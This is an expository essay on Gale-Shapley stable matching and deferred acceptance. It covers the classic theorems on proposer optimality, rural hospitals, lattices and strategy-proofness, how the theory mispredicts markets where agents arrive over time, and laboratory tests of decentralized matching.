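# Gale-Shapley stable matching and why it mispredicts markets where agents arrive over time

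## Stable matchings and deferred acceptance in a one-shot market

In a two-sided matching market, members of two separate groups pair up, and each cares who their partner is. Examples include medical graduates and hospitals, pupils and schools, and men and women looking for a spouse. Prices play little or no part in these markets. A hospital does not auction its training posts, and a pupil cannot outbid others for a place at a popular public school. Game theorists use stable matchings to describe the outcome of such a market. A matching is a list of who pairs with whom and who stays single. It is stable if no one would do better by leaving their partner to be single, and no two people would both do better by pairing with each other instead.

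David Gale of Brown University and Lloyd Shapley of the RAND Corporation introduced stable matching in 1962, together with deferred acceptance, a procedure that always finds a stable matching. Shapley shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in economics with Alvin Roth, who had applied the theory to real labour markets and school systems. Gale had died in 2008. The theory predicts well when everyone is present at once and matches once. It predicts less well when people arrive over time, which is how many of them find a job or a spouse. The errors come from assumptions in the 1962 theory that are easy to overlook because they do no harm in a one-shot market.

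### A problem about waiting lists

*College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962, reprinted 2013) starts with the problem of how many applicants a college should admit. A college with room for q students can't make only q offers, since some applicants will decline. How many extra offers it should make depends on where else the applicants have applied, how they rank those colleges and which will admit them, and the admissions office may know none of this. Waiting lists pass part of the problem on to the applicants. Someone with an offer from one college and a place on the waiting list of a better one has to choose between accepting the offer and waiting for a vacancy that may not come.

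The original difficulty was partly one of timing, and Gale and Shapley removed time from the problem. Everyone ranks everyone on the other side beforehand, and no acceptance becomes final until all the offers have gone out. They then simplified further, to a community of n men and n women in which each person marries at most once, and conceded that they had "abandoned reality altogether". Applicants in this model no longer have to gamble on a waiting list, but that gamble returns as soon as some agents arrive late.

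### Matching, blocking and stability

A one-shot market has two finite sets of agents, A and B. Each agent a in A ranks the members of B and the option of staying single, without ties, and each b in B ranks the members of A and staying single in the same way. These rankings can be represented by numbers, as Doval (2022) does in *Dynamically stable matching* for the markets with late arrivals discussed below. Let u(a, b) be how much a values b as a partner and v(a, b) how much b values a, with the value of being single set to zero: u(a, a) = v(b, b) = 0. A partner worth less than zero is unacceptable. As long as everything happens at one date, only the order of the numbers matters.

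A matching is a function μ that assigns each agent either a partner on the other side or, if the agent stays single, the agent itself. Matches are mutual, so μ(a) = b exactly when μ(b) = a.

An agent can object to a matching alone. If u(a, μ(a)) < 0, then a would rather be single than stay with the partner on the list, and nobody can stop a from leaving. A matching to which nobody has this objection is individually rational. Two agents can also object together. The pair (a, b) is a blocking pair if

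u(a, b) > u(a, μ(a)) and v(a, b) > v(μ(b), b),

that is, if a and b both prefer each other to what the matching gives them. A stable matching is an individually rational matching with no blocking pair.

A larger group can gain by leaving together only if some pair or single person in it could already gain by leaving. Suppose six people leave, re-sort among themselves, and all gain. Any two of them who pair up in the new arrangement both gain, so they were already a blocking pair, and anyone who gains by becoming single could have left alone. This is why Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, can equate the stable matchings with the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition of any size can improve on for its own members.

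A matching can be stable even if many agents are unhappy with their partners. An agent may prefer many others to their own partner, as long as none of those others would also prefer the agent to their current partner. Gale and Shapley give an example with three men and three women in which every man gets his first choice and every woman her last. This matching is stable because no man prefers another woman to his partner. Two of the other five possible matchings are also stable. In another of their examples, with four men and four women, only one matching is stable, and none of the eight people gets their first choice.

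### Deferred acceptance, proposal by proposal

In deferred acceptance, agents on one side of the market propose to agents on the other. Each proposer starts with their first choice. An agent who receives proposals provisionally keeps the best acceptable one and rejects the rest. Each rejected proposer then proposes to the next acceptable agent on their list, who may drop a proposal they already hold for a better one. Once there are no more proposals to make, the provisional pairs become final.

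A small example from Roth illustrates the procedure. Here, side A represents three graduates and side B represents three employers with one post each. All six find everyone on the other side acceptable and rank them as follows, best first.

| Graduate | Ranking | Employer | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | b₂, b₁, b₃ | b₁ | a₁, a₂, a₃ |
| a₂ | b₁, b₂, b₃ | b₂ | a₃, a₁, a₂ |
| a₃ | b₁, b₂, b₃ | b₃ | a₁, a₂, a₃ |

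With the graduates proposing, the run takes five rounds and seven proposals.

| Round | Proposals | Held after the round | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a₁ to b₂, a₂ to b₁, a₃ to b₁ | b₁ holds a₂, b₂ holds a₁ | a₃ |
| 2 | a₃ to b₂ | b₁ holds a₂, b₂ holds a₃ | a₁ |
| 3 | a₁ to b₁ | b₁ holds a₁, b₂ holds a₃ | a₂ |
| 4 | a₂ to b₂ | b₁ holds a₁, b₂ holds a₃ | a₂ |
| 5 | a₂ to b₃ | b₁ holds a₁, b₂ holds a₃, b₃ holds a₂ | nobody |

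The final matching pairs a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₃ and a₃ with b₂. After the first round, a₁ and a₂ were each tentatively matched with their favourite employer, but the rejection of a₃ set off a chain of rejections in which both lost their places.

If employers had been bound by their first acceptance, b₂ would have hired a₁ in round 1, b₁ would have hired a₂, and a₃ would have ended up with b₃. That matching is unstable because a₃ prefers b₂ to b₃ and b₂ prefers a₃ to a₁. Deferred acceptance reaches a stable matching because b₂ can release a₁ when a₃ applies one round later.

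If the employers propose instead, the algorithm reaches the same three pairs in this example after only two rounds and four proposals. In general, the two versions can produce different stable matchings, each the best for the side that proposes.

### Why the procedure stops, and why its result is stable

No graduate proposes twice to the same employer, so with n agents on each side the procedure stops after at most n² proposals. Gale and Shapley give a tighter limit of n² − 2n + 2 rounds for the case in which everyone is acceptable to everyone. Once an employer receives a proposal, it always holds some graduate, so the procedure ends as soon as the last employer receives its first proposal. That employer receives only one proposal and the other n − 1 employers receive at most n each, for a total of at most n(n − 1) + 1. The first round includes n of these proposals and every later round includes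 at least one, so there are at most n² − 2n + 2 rounds. For n = 3 the limits are seven proposals and five rounds, so Roth's example is as slow as a market of its size can be.

The final matching is stable. Nobody has an unacceptable partner, because graduates propose only to acceptable employers, and employers hold only acceptable graduates. There are also no blocking pairs. Suppose a graduate a prefers an employer b to a's final partner, or to being single if a has none. Since a proposes in order of preference, a must have proposed to b, and b must have rejected a, either immediately or after holding a for a while. If b rejected a as unacceptable, b does not want to match with a. Otherwise, b rejected a for a graduate it preferred. An employer replaces a held graduate only with one it prefers, so b also prefers its final partner to a. In either case, (a, b) is not a blocking pair.

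The argument holds for any rankings, so every market of this kind has a stable matching. It also holds when the two sides are unequal in number. If there are more graduates than posts, some graduates run out of employers to ask and stay unmatched. The argument also extends to colleges with several places. A college with quota q keeps the best q applicants so far on its waiting list and rejects the rest, and when the applications stop it admits everyone on the list.

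Without two sides, a stable matching may not exist. Gale and Shapley show this with four boys who have to share two rooms. The first boy likes the second best, the second likes the third best, the third likes the first best, and all three put the fourth boy last. Whoever rooms with the fourth boy would prefer either of the other two, and one of them ranks him first, so those two would rather room together. Every way of filling the rooms therefore has a blocking pair. The proof for two-sided markets needs proposers to move only down their lists and receivers to move only up theirs, and these separate roles don't exist when anyone can pair with anyone.

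### A rule for a clearinghouse and a prediction about free dealing

Economists use this theory in two ways. One is as a rule for running a market, where an organiser collects rankings from both sides, runs deferred acceptance on a computer and announces the pairs. Most American doctors get their first jobs through a clearinghouse that has worked on similar lines since the early 1950s, and Roth describes how New York City's high schools and Boston's public schools later adopted versions of the procedure. The organiser produces stability by design, but only relative to the rankings people submit, and whether those are truthful depends on people's incentives.

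The other use of stable matching is to predict outcomes in markets without an organiser. People make offers, accept, break off and try elsewhere, and theorists predict that they will reach a stable matching because in any other matching, at least one person or pair has both a reason and an opportunity to change it. Roth suggests that several people discovered deferred acceptance independently partly because it captures a "folk idea" of how markets operate. Echenique, Robinson-Cortés and Yariv (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Decentralized Matching*, note that the prediction assumes all agents know everyone's preferences, including their own, and can match with one another freely.

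The existence proof alone does not justify this forecast, since it does not cover what people do when nobody runs the procedure for them. Echenique and colleagues give a market with two agents on each side in which agents who act on every opportunity can cycle. The agents are f₁ and f₂ on one side and c₁ and c₂ on the other. Each f prefers the c with the same number, each c prefers the f with the other number, and everyone prefers either partner to being single. At the start, f₁ and c₁ are together and the other two are single. Then c₁ leaves f₁ for f₂, f₂ leaves c₁ for c₂, c₂ leaves f₂ for f₁, and f₁ leaves c₂ for c₁, which restores the starting position. Each step satisfies a blocking pair, and the four agents could repeat the cycle forever.

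Roth and John Vande Vate proved in 1990, however, that from any starting point at least one sequence of blocking pairs leads to a stable matching. In this small market, it would be enough for the two agents left single at any point to pair up with each other. But the existence of such a path doesn't mean people will find it, so the prediction was always partly a claim about behaviour, which evidence could support or undermine. Late arrivals cast doubt on the prediction more directly than on any other part of the theory, though an organiser who can make everybody wait until the closing date avoids this problem.

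### What makes the market one-shot

In a one-shot market, all agents are present at the same time and match once. The term combines several assumptions that can fail separately.

- Everyone is present together. Che (2026), in *Dynamic Market Design*, a survey of the newer literature, points out that the classic models, Gale and Shapley's among them, describe markets whose participants all have to be there simultaneously. In kidney exchange, public housing and ride-hailing they come at random times.
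- Any a can meet any b. Two people who would prefer each other but never come across one another pose no threat to a matching, even though on paper they block it.
- Agents can drop a provisional match at no cost. In the worked example b₂ drops a₁ and b₁ drops a₂, and without those two moves the result would have been unstable.
- Agents know the rankings. To take part in deferred acceptance one needs to know only one's own, but the forecast about free dealing usually rests on everyone knowing everyone's. Even one's own ranking can be too much to ask. *Trial-and-Error Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (2024) deals with markets in which agents find out what they like only by matching repeatedly and seeing how it goes.
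- Being single has a fixed value. An agent who turns down a partner gets zero, whatever everyone else does.

Doval stresses that in a one-period market, the description of the market tells us the value of remaining unmatched. If more agents will arrive later, turning someone down today means waiting, and the value of waiting depends on who arrives and who else is still unmatched by then.

The effect of relaxing one assumption also depends on the others. If agents arrive at different dates but can drop their partners freely and care only about their final partner, latecomers can break into existing pairs, and the last date looks much like a one-shot market. Binding matches aren't a problem either if everybody is present to compare offers before signing. The static notion becomes hard to apply when late arrivals and binding matches occur together.

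### Arrival dates, delay and matches for good

In Doval's model, the market lasts for a finite number of periods, T. In period t, a group Aₜ joins side A and a group Bₜ joins side B, and either group may be empty. These newcomers can match in period t, as can anyone still unmatched from earlier periods. Matches are irreversible, so partners who pair up leave the market for good. Child adoption is one of Doval's examples, and parts of the labour market come close to fitting the model.

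Waiting reduces the value of a match. Each agent has a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, and an agent a who matches with b after waiting k periods gets δᵏ · u(a, b), valued at the start of the wait. The sizes of the utilities now matter as well as their order, because an impatient agent may choose a mediocre partner today over a good one next year.

The basic version assumes that everyone foresees exactly who will arrive and when. Doval and Schenone (2024) remark in *Consistent Conjectures in Dynamic Matching Markets* that they make this assumption to keep the notation simple and that their results extend to random arrivals. When T = 1, the framework reduces to Gale and Shapley's market and their definition of stability.

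With T larger than 1, there are two obvious ways to carry the static notion over.

The first is to form the pooled market, which treats everyone who will ever arrive as present and able to commit now, with preferences that account for delay. One then looks for a stable matching of this static market. One can also run deferred acceptance on it, with all of A₁, A₂ and so on proposing to all of B₁, B₂ and so on. Doval calls this a dynamic version of deferred acceptance.

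The alternative is spot matching. Each period, the agents present are matched stably without regard to later arrivals. The matched pairs leave, and the process repeats with those who remain and any new arrivals. In practice, admissions systems that assign places in several stages often work this way. *Decentralized Dynamic Stable Matching* (2026) also applies the static definition to the active players in each round, but its players are rematched every round, so having a poor partner in one round does not prevent a player from getting a better one later.

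Roth's six-agent example shows how much the two can differ. The rankings stay the same, and each graduate values their first choice at 3, their second at 2 and their third at 1. Employer b₁ opens its post only in period 2, while everyone else is there from the start.

Under spot matching, the three graduates face only b₂ and b₃ in period 1. All three prefer b₂ to b₃, and b₂ hires its favourite, a₃. Of the remaining two graduates, b₃ prefers a₁, so they match and leave the market. Both employers have turned down a₂, so she waits until period 2, when she matches with b₁, her first choice. But a₁ has matched with her last choice, although she prefers b₁ and b₁ ranks her first.

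The pooled market produces a different matching from spot matching if the graduates are patient. For a₁, waiting for b₁ is worth 2δ and taking b₃ at once is worth 1, so she prefers to wait whenever δ is above one half. The pooled market then has only one stable matching, the same one as in the original example. In period 1, a₃ goes to b₂ and a₂ to b₃, and in period 2, a₁ joins b₁. If δ is below one half, a₁ prefers b₃ now, and the pooled market yields the same pairs as spot matching.

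Spot matching fails a patient a₁ because it gives waiting no value, as if b₁ would never arrive. The pooled market avoids that mistake, but it does so by assuming that a₁ and b₁ can agree to match in period 1, before b₁ has arrived. The assumption is harmless in this market because b₁ ranks a₁ first and will accept her no matter who else remains. If b₁ preferred a₂, however, a₁ could count on b₁ only if a₂ had already left, and a₁ has to decide about b₃ before she can see whether a₂ has left.

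## What the classic theorems predict

In a one-shot market, a₁ would know who is in the market and that nobody leaves before the end. A handful of theorems, most from between 1962 and 1990, would also narrow down what can happen to her. They cover which side of the market does well, who stays single, who gains by lying about their preferences, and whether people who deal freely can reach a stable matching.

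The four-agent market in which blocking pairs can cycle illustrates nearly all of this. Here are its rankings again, with graduates on one side and employers on the other. Everyone prefers either partner to being single.

| Graduate | Ranking | Employer | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | b₁, b₂ | b₁ | a₂, a₁ |
| a₂ | b₂, b₁ | b₂ | a₁, a₂ |

Each graduate's favourite employer ranks her last, and exactly two matchings are stable. In the graduate-best matching, a₁ goes to b₁ and a₂ to b₂, so both graduates get their first choice and both employers get their second. In the employer-best matching, a₁ goes to b₂ and a₂ to b₁, so the employers get their first choices. Any other matching leaves a graduate and an employer unmatched who would both rather be matched to each other.

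### Best for one side, worst for the other

In this market, deferred acceptance takes one round to find the graduate-best matching if the graduates propose, or the employer-best matching if the employers propose. Gale and Shapley proved that in every market with strict rankings, deferred acceptance finds the best stable matching for the proposing side. An employer is achievable for a graduate if at least one stable matching pairs them. When graduates propose, every graduate gets her favourite achievable employer. This result is surprisingly strong because it means that no graduate loses her favourite achievable employer to another graduate.

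The proof shows that no graduate is ever rejected by an achievable employer. Suppose this does happen, and consider the first time. Employer b rejects a in favour of a′, although some stable matching μ pairs a with b. Every employer a′ prefers to b has already rejected her, and none of them is achievable for her because this is the first such rejection. She therefore prefers b to whatever she gets in μ. Since b also prefers a′ to a, the pair (a′, b) blocks μ, which contradicts its stability.

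When the graduates propose, every employer gets the worst outcome it can have in any stable matching. Suppose employer b is matched with graduate a when the graduates propose, but has someone worse, or nobody, in another stable matching μ. Then a prefers b to her outcome in μ, because b is her best achievable employer, and b prefers a to its outcome in μ. The two of them therefore block μ, which contradicts the assumption that μ is stable.

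The designer of a clearinghouse therefore chooses which side benefits by choosing which side proposes. In a market with no organiser, the theorem gives only bounds. In the example, b₁ should always fill its post with either a₁ or a₂, but the theory doesn't determine which.

"Best" here means best among stable matchings, and graduates can sometimes do better in an unstable one. In the six-agent market from the previous section, deferred acceptance gives a₁ and a₃ their second choices and a₂ her last. If a₁ and a₃ swapped employers, both would have their first choice and a₂ would be no worse off. But Roth proved in 1982 that no matching acceptable to the employers can make *every* graduate strictly better off. If one did, each graduate's new employer would have to be one that rejected her during the run. There are as many such employers as graduates, and each held somebody from its first rejection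 onwards, so exactly these employers hired all the graduates. The last proposal of the run must have gone to an employer with an empty post, since otherwise it would have displaced a graduate who had to propose again. That employer hired a graduate without ever rejecting anybody, which contradicts the conclusion that every employer who hired had rejected someone.

### Who stays single

If we add a third graduate, a₃, who would take either job but whom both employers rank last, the same two matchings are still stable, and a₃ is single in both. D. G. McVitie and L. B. Wilson proved in 1970 that all of a market's stable matchings leave the same agents single, a result now known as the lone wolf theorem.

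It follows from the previous theorem by counting. Graduates do at least as well in the graduate-best matching as in any other stable matching μ, so every graduate with a job in μ also has one in the graduate-best matching. Employers do no better there than in μ, so every employer that fills its post there also fills it in μ. Moving from μ to the graduate-best matching can therefore only add employed graduates and only remove filled posts. Every matching has as many employed graduates as filled posts, so the same graduates are employed and the same posts are filled in both matchings.

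To handle a hospital with q posts, Roth replaces it with q one-post copies that share its ranking of graduates. Each graduate lists the copies consecutively in the hospital's place on her list. This works if the hospital's preferences are responsive, meaning that it prefers the better of two graduates whoever else it hires. The lone wolf theorem then applies to the copies, so each hospital fills the same number of posts in every stable matching.

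A hospital with vacancies even hires the same graduates in every stable matching. Suppose it hires graduate s in the graduate-best matching but not in a stable matching μ. Then s prefers this hospital to her outcome in μ, and the hospital has a free post for her there, so the two block μ. The hospital must therefore hire everyone in μ that it hires in the graduate-best matching, and since it hires the same number in both, it hires the same people. *Preference cycles in stable matchings* (Ciupan, 2018) states these results together as the rural hospitals theorem.

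The rural hospitals theorem is named after rural American hospitals that had trouble filling their posts. Biró, Hassidim and colleagues (2020) recall in *The Large Core of College Admission Markets* that some people suggested the residency match could send more doctors there by treating graduates and hospitals differently. The theorem shows that this cannot work if the match stays stable and the rankings stay the same. A rural hospital that wants more doctors has to make more doctors want to come, for instance by paying them better.

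A stable matching can leave more agents single than necessary. Gutin, Neary and Yeo (2026) show in *Note on the size of a stable matching* that if some individually rational matching contains n pairs, every stable matching contains at least n/2. At least one member of each of those n pairs must have a partner in the stable matching, or the two would block it. So at least n people have partners, which makes at least n/2 pairs. Some markets reach this bound. Suppose one worker and one firm are each other's first choice, a second worker would accept only that firm, and a second firm would accept only that worker. The stable matching pairs the first worker with the first firm and leaves the other two unmatched, although both workers could have had jobs. An employment office that wanted to fill as many posts as possible would have to separate the first pair, who would then both prefer each other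 to their assigned partners.

### Combining stable matchings

With only two stable matchings, it is easy to say which one the graduates prefer, but with more, graduates can disagree. Suppose we put two copies of the market side by side, as two towns whose residents all prefer anyone in their own town to anyone in the other. Each town can have its graduate-best or its employer-best matching, which makes four stable matchings in all. Two of these are graduate-best in one town and employer-best in the other, and graduates in each town prefer the one that is graduate-best in their own.

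John Conway found a way to settle such disagreements, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported in 1976. Take any two stable matchings μ and ν, and let each graduate choose whichever of her two employers she prefers. No two graduates choose the same employer. To see why, suppose a chooses b, her partner in μ, and a′ also chooses b, her partner in ν. If b prefers a to a′, then a and b block ν, and if b prefers a′ to a, then a′ and b block μ. Both cases contradict stability, so the graduates' choices form a matching.

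This new matching is also stable. If graduate a and employer b blocked it, a would prefer b to both her old employers, and b would prefer a to its new partner, which it also had in μ or in ν. The pair would then have blocked that earlier matching. An employer to which nobody points was single in both matchings, by the lone wolf theorem. Letting every graduate point to her less preferred employer also gives a stable matching. Mathematicians call an ordered set with this property a lattice, and here the graduate-best matching is at the top and the employer-best one is at the bottom.

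The employers' order is the reverse. Ciupan's proofs show why by following the agents who change partners between two stable matchings. These agents form rings in which each agent prefers the next agent to the previous one. In the small market, the ring is a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and back to a₁. Pairing each graduate with the next agent in the ring gives the graduate-best matching, and pairing her with the previous agent gives the employer-best matching, so a switch that benefits the graduates hurts the employers.

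The lattice predicts that the conflict over stable outcomes is between the two sides of the market. Graduates can all agree on which stable matching is best, even though they compete for the same posts. There may also be stable compromises between the two sides' favorite matchings. In Gale and Shapley's example with three men and three women, one of the three stable matchings gives everyone their second choice. Both the lattice and the lone wolf theorem can fail when agents arrive over time.

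Because the stable matchings are also the core, the theory predicts that no group of hospitals and graduates can gain by leaving a stable matching to set up a rival clearinghouse. Stable matchings are also efficient when both sides' preferences count. If another matching helped someone and hurt nobody, that person's new partner would also have changed partners and, with strict rankings, must also have gained. The two of them would then have blocked the original matching.

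### Who gains by lying

Lester Dubins and David Freedman in 1981, and Roth in 1982, proved that when graduates propose in a clearinghouse, no graduate can do better than to submit her true ranking, whatever the others submit. In game theory terms, truth-telling is a dominant strategy. Intuitively, a graduate loses nothing by asking for a long shot first, because if b₁ turns a₁ down, b₂ will consider her exactly as it would have if she had asked there first.

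The original proofs were difficult, but there is a shorter one. Suppose a graduate lies and the resulting matching, ν, gives her an employer she prefers to the one she would get by being honest. Let G be the graduates, including her, who do better in ν than in the honest run, and let H be their employers in ν. To rule this out, it is enough to find a pair that blocks ν and contains no one who lied. Such a pair would also block ν under the submitted rankings, so deferred acceptance could not have produced ν.

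Each employer in H rejected its ν-partner during the honest run, so it finished that run with someone it likes better. If one of these employers, b, finished with a graduate outside G, she also prefers b to her partner in ν, so they block ν. Otherwise, the members of G only trade the employers in H among themselves. The employer that receives the last proposal from G in the honest run has already rejected its ν-partner, so it is holding a graduate it likes better than that partner, and it now drops her. She can't belong to G, because she would then have to propose again, and G has no proposals left. She prefers this employer to her honest result, and therefore to her partner in ν, so she and the employer block ν.

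No procedure that always picks a stable matching can make it safe for both sides to report their preferences honestly. Roth proves this with the four-agent market, where the procedure must pick one of the two stable matchings. If it picks the graduate-best one, b₁ can gain by claiming that a₁ is unacceptable. When a₁ applies, b₁ rejects her and she goes to b₂, which drops a₂ for her. Then a₂ goes to b₁, which gets its first choice rather than its second. If the procedure picks the employer-best matching, a graduate can gain in the same way.

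This lie is a truncation, in which b₁ keeps its true order but ends its list early. Roth notes that any agent who gets less than their best achievable partner could gain by cutting the list just below that partner, provided the others are honest. But the agent has to know who is achievable to do this safely. If b₂ actually ranked a₂ first, b₂ would keep a₂, and b₁ would end up with an empty post when it could have had a₁. Applicants may also have reason to shorten their lists where admissions run in stages.

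Employers with several posts can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences, even when they make the offers. Suppose a hospital with two posts ranks doctors 2, 1, 3, and a clinic with one post ranks them 1, 2, 3. Doctors 1 and 3 prefer the hospital, and doctor 2 prefers the clinic. If the hospital is honest, it makes offers to doctors 1 and 2. Doctor 1 turns down the clinic, so the clinic makes an offer to doctor 2, who leaves the hospital, and the hospital ends up with doctors 1 and 3. If the hospital never makes doctor 1 an offer, the clinic hires her and the hospital gets doctors 2 and 3, which it prefers. Roth proved in 1985 that no stable procedure makes honesty a dominant strategy for all hospitals with several posts.

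A graduate can also help others by shortening her list. In the six-agent market, a₂ is matched with b₃ whatever she does, but if she lists only b₃, then a₁ and a₃ both get their first choices. She has no reason to do this unless they pay her, but even a small payment would leave all three better off.

### Whether free dealing reaches a stable matching

Without a clearinghouse, the four-agent market can cycle, but it doesn't have to. When one pair is matched and the other two agents are single, there are always exactly two blocking pairs, and only one leads directly to a stable matching.

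| Pair together now | Next pair, if the market settles | Next pair, if it keeps cycling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ and b₁ | a₂ and b₂ | a₂ and b₁ |
| a₂ and b₁ | a₁ and b₂ | a₂ and b₂ |
| a₂ and b₂ | a₁ and b₁ | a₁ and b₂ |
| a₁ and b₂ | a₂ and b₁ | a₁ and b₁ |

The agents stay in the cycle only if they pick the right-hand column every time. If a coin toss decides instead, the chance that they are still cycling after ten steps is less than one in a thousand. Rudov (2024), in *Fragile Stable Matchings*, works out where they stop. Let p be the chance that a market starting with a₁ and b₁ together ends in the employer-best matching. Half the time, the market settles at once in the graduate-best matching. The other half, it moves to the second row, where the same problem appears with the two sides reversed. So p = ½(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3.

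The cycle also depends on odd choices. In the first row a₂ joins b₁, although she prefers b₂, which is free and would take her. *Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc* (Schipper and Zhang, 2025) makes a similar complaint about Knuth's 1976 cycle, which has three men and three women. At the first of that cycle's eight matchings, a woman leaves with one man when another whom she likes better is equally willing. If she chose the man she prefers, the market would be stable one step later.

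Schipper and Zhang show that a market can cycle even when people choose sensibly. They construct a market with four agents on each side in which, at every step, exactly one blocking pair consists of two people who are each other's best available option. Even if that pair always gets together, the market never settles. They conclude that some friction, which occasionally stops the best-suited pair from meeting, is necessary to guarantee stability in every possible market, though in many particular markets it may not help.

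Knuth asked whether some sequence of blocking pairs always leads from an unstable matching to a stable one. *Random Paths to Stability in Two-Sided Matching* (Roth and Vande Vate, 1990) proves that one does by building up a settled group, which has no blocking pairs inside it and no members matched to outsiders. After anyone with an unacceptable partner has left that partner, the proof starts with an existing pair, or with a single agent if there are no pairs, and then enlarges the group.

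1. If an outsider forms a blocking pair with someone in the group, the outsider joins and takes the best partner available there. This may leave a member of the group single. That member then takes the best partner with whom he or she forms a blocking pair inside the group, which may leave another member single, and so on.
2. If no outsider blocks with anyone in the group but two outsiders block with each other, they pair up and both join. Neither blocked with anyone in the group before, and both are now better off, so they still don't.

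The chain in the first step has to end. If the newcomer is a graduate, only graduates lose their partners along the way, and each move gives some employer a graduate it likes better, which can happen only finitely many times. When the chain stops, the group is settled again and larger than before. The matching is stable by the time the group contains everyone.

In the small market, the group starts as a₁ and b₁. When a₂ joins, she takes b₁, leaving a₁ unmatched. Then b₂ joins. Either graduate would accept b₂, which takes a₁, and the result is the employer-best matching.

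The proof treats people as if they entered the market one at a time, and late entry does no damage because those already there can drop their partners. The proof also depends on the dropped partners being able to stay single. Knuth's question was about a process in which the two abandoned partners must marry each other. *Improved Paths to Stability for the Stable Marriage Problem* (Garg and Hu, 2020) reports work from the 1990s showing that, under this rule, some markets have starting points that never lead to stability.

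If every blocking pair always has some chance of being next, the market will eventually follow one of these paths to the end, so random matching reaches stability with probability one, but it may take a very long time. With n agents on each side, Roth and Vande Vate's path has at most 2n³ steps, but people who match at random won't usually follow it. Rudov proves that adding a small proportion of new agents to any market with a unique stable matching can make the time to settle grow exponentially with n. Near the stable matching, far more blocking pairs lead away from it than towards it. Markets in which all employers rank the graduates the same way settle much faster, in an expected time of order n³. The top graduate and her favourite employer stay together once they have met, then the next graduate settles, and so on down the ranking.

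Rudov also finds that random blocking can lead from any unstable matching to any stable one, unless the market contains a group like one of the two towns above, whose members can settle among themselves in more than one way and never seek partners outside it. In simulated markets with 14 agents on each side, Rudov broke up one pair in a stable matching and then let blocking pairs form at random. The market returned to the same stable matching only 40 to 50 per cent of the time. Real people have more foresight than the simulated agents, so the simulations probably overstate how often a market would end up in a different matching. Still, they are a reason for caution about studies that observe a market once, assume it is stable and infer people's preferences from who is matched with whom.

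### How many stable matchings to expect

The more stable matchings a market has, the less precise the forecast. Boris Pittel showed in 1989 that a large market with n agents on each side and completely random rankings has, on average, roughly n ln n/e stable matchings, or about 2,500 when n is 1,000. These matchings also differ a great deal. In a market of that size, the formulas put an employer's partner at about 7th on its list, on average, in the employer-best matching and at about 145th in the graduate-best one.

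This picture changes completely if one side has a single extra member. In *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets*, Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2017) found that the stable matching is then essentially unique. Agents on the short side get one of their top choices, while those on the long side either stay single or do hardly better than they would with a random partner. In an earlier version (2013), they showed that with n men and n + 1 women, the average rank of the men's wives on their husbands' lists is at most 3 ln n, or about 21 when n is 1,000.

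The small market shows how one extra person can do this. If a₃ returns and b₁ ranks her second instead of last, ahead of a₁, then a₃ and b₁ block the graduate-best matching, and the employer-best one is the only stable matching left. Both a₁ and a₂ drop to their second choice, and a₃ is still unmatched. With random rankings and many agents, there is nearly always someone like a₃ who blocks the matchings that are better for the long side. However, according to a follow-up paper, *The Competition for Partners in Matching Markets* (2020), the short side's advantage appears only when agents rank more than about (ln n)² partners, which is about 48 for n = 1,000.

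A small set of stable matchings would make the forecast precise and remove most of the incentive to truncate rankings, since hardly anyone would have a better achievable partner. Several studies of clearinghouse data find small sets, though Rudov points out that they use reported rankings, which may not be the true ones.

Hungarian university admissions are a different kind of counterexample. Applicants care about money as well as the programme, and many programmes offer both state-funded and self-funded places. Biró and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a college that has one place of each type. A rich applicant prefers the funded place but would pay if she had to, while a poor applicant can attend only with funding. The college prefers the rich applicant, but most of all it wants to fill both places.

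If the rich applicant gets the funded place, the poor applicant is left out and the unfunded place stays empty. This outcome is stable because the rich applicant won't agree to give up her funding and pay. If she pays and the poor applicant gets the funding, that is stable too, because the college won't give up a student to save her the fees. One stable outcome fills one place and the other fills two, so the rural hospitals theorem fails. The applicants also disagree about which outcome is better, so no stable outcome is best for both.

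Biró and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the national admissions data for 2007. The two versions of deferred acceptance gave almost identical results, much as the earlier studies would suggest. But they also computed a stable allocation in which programmes withhold funding from applicants who would come anyway. This allocation changed the outcome for 8.3 per cent of applicants and admitted 1.9 per cent more applicants overall, with about 2,100 people gaining a place and about 600 losing one.

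The journal version, *The Large Core of College Admission Markets* (2025), finds that few stable allocations award funding by merit, but that the full set of stable allocations is large when applicants differ in how they weigh the programme against the money. A new algorithm alone would not be enough to move to one of the other allocations, because applicants who could afford the fees would have a reason to pretend that they couldn't.

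## Laboratory markets and medical clearinghouses, where the prediction holds

In a real labour market, observers seldom know participants' preferences, so it is hard to tell whether people reach a stable matching faster than they would if randomly chosen blocking pairs matched. Experimenters solve this problem by setting the preferences themselves, paying each participant according to the partner he or she ends up with.

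### Sixteen people and 128 payoffs

Echenique and colleagues ran markets of this kind with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each market had eight "foods" on one side and eight "colours" on the other. Every participant could see what both members of each possible pair would earn, 128 amounts in all, and who was currently matched with whom. Participants could make one offer at a time to anyone on the other side, including someone who already had a partner. The recipient had ten seconds to reply, and accepting a new offer cancelled any earlier match. The market closed after 30 seconds without a new offer, and participants earned only from the match they held at that point.

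These rules satisfy nearly all the assumptions of a one-shot market. Everyone is present from start to finish, anyone can approach anyone, and anyone can drop a partner without penalty. Anyone who still wants to make an offer can also keep the market open, whereas a fixed deadline could end it partway through a chain of rejections. Participants still have to find a stable matching themselves, and nobody can pick one out by looking at 128 numbers.

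Participants found a stable matching in 75 of the 85 markets, or 88 per cent. On average, a market took 46 offers, about three per person, and reached its final matching in 1.6 minutes.

| Type of market | Markets | Ended stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One stable matching | 30 | 27 |
| Two separate groups, each with two stable matchings | 35 | 33 |
| Five stable matchings, three possible stable partners for each person | 20 | 15 |

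The ten failures mostly came close to stability. Only a fifth of the people in them could still form a blocking pair, and the median loss from leaving such pairs unformed was about 9 cents.

The students also avoided the cycles that Knuth worried about. When Echenique and colleagues simulated the markets with five stable matchings and let blocking pairs form at random, a market needed 682 offers on average. The students needed 59 on average, and never more than 109. They turned down more than a third of the offers that would have immediately improved their position, which suggests some foresight. But much of the difference may have a simpler explanation. In simulations where more profitable blocking pairs were more likely to form, the number of offers fell to roughly the laboratory level.

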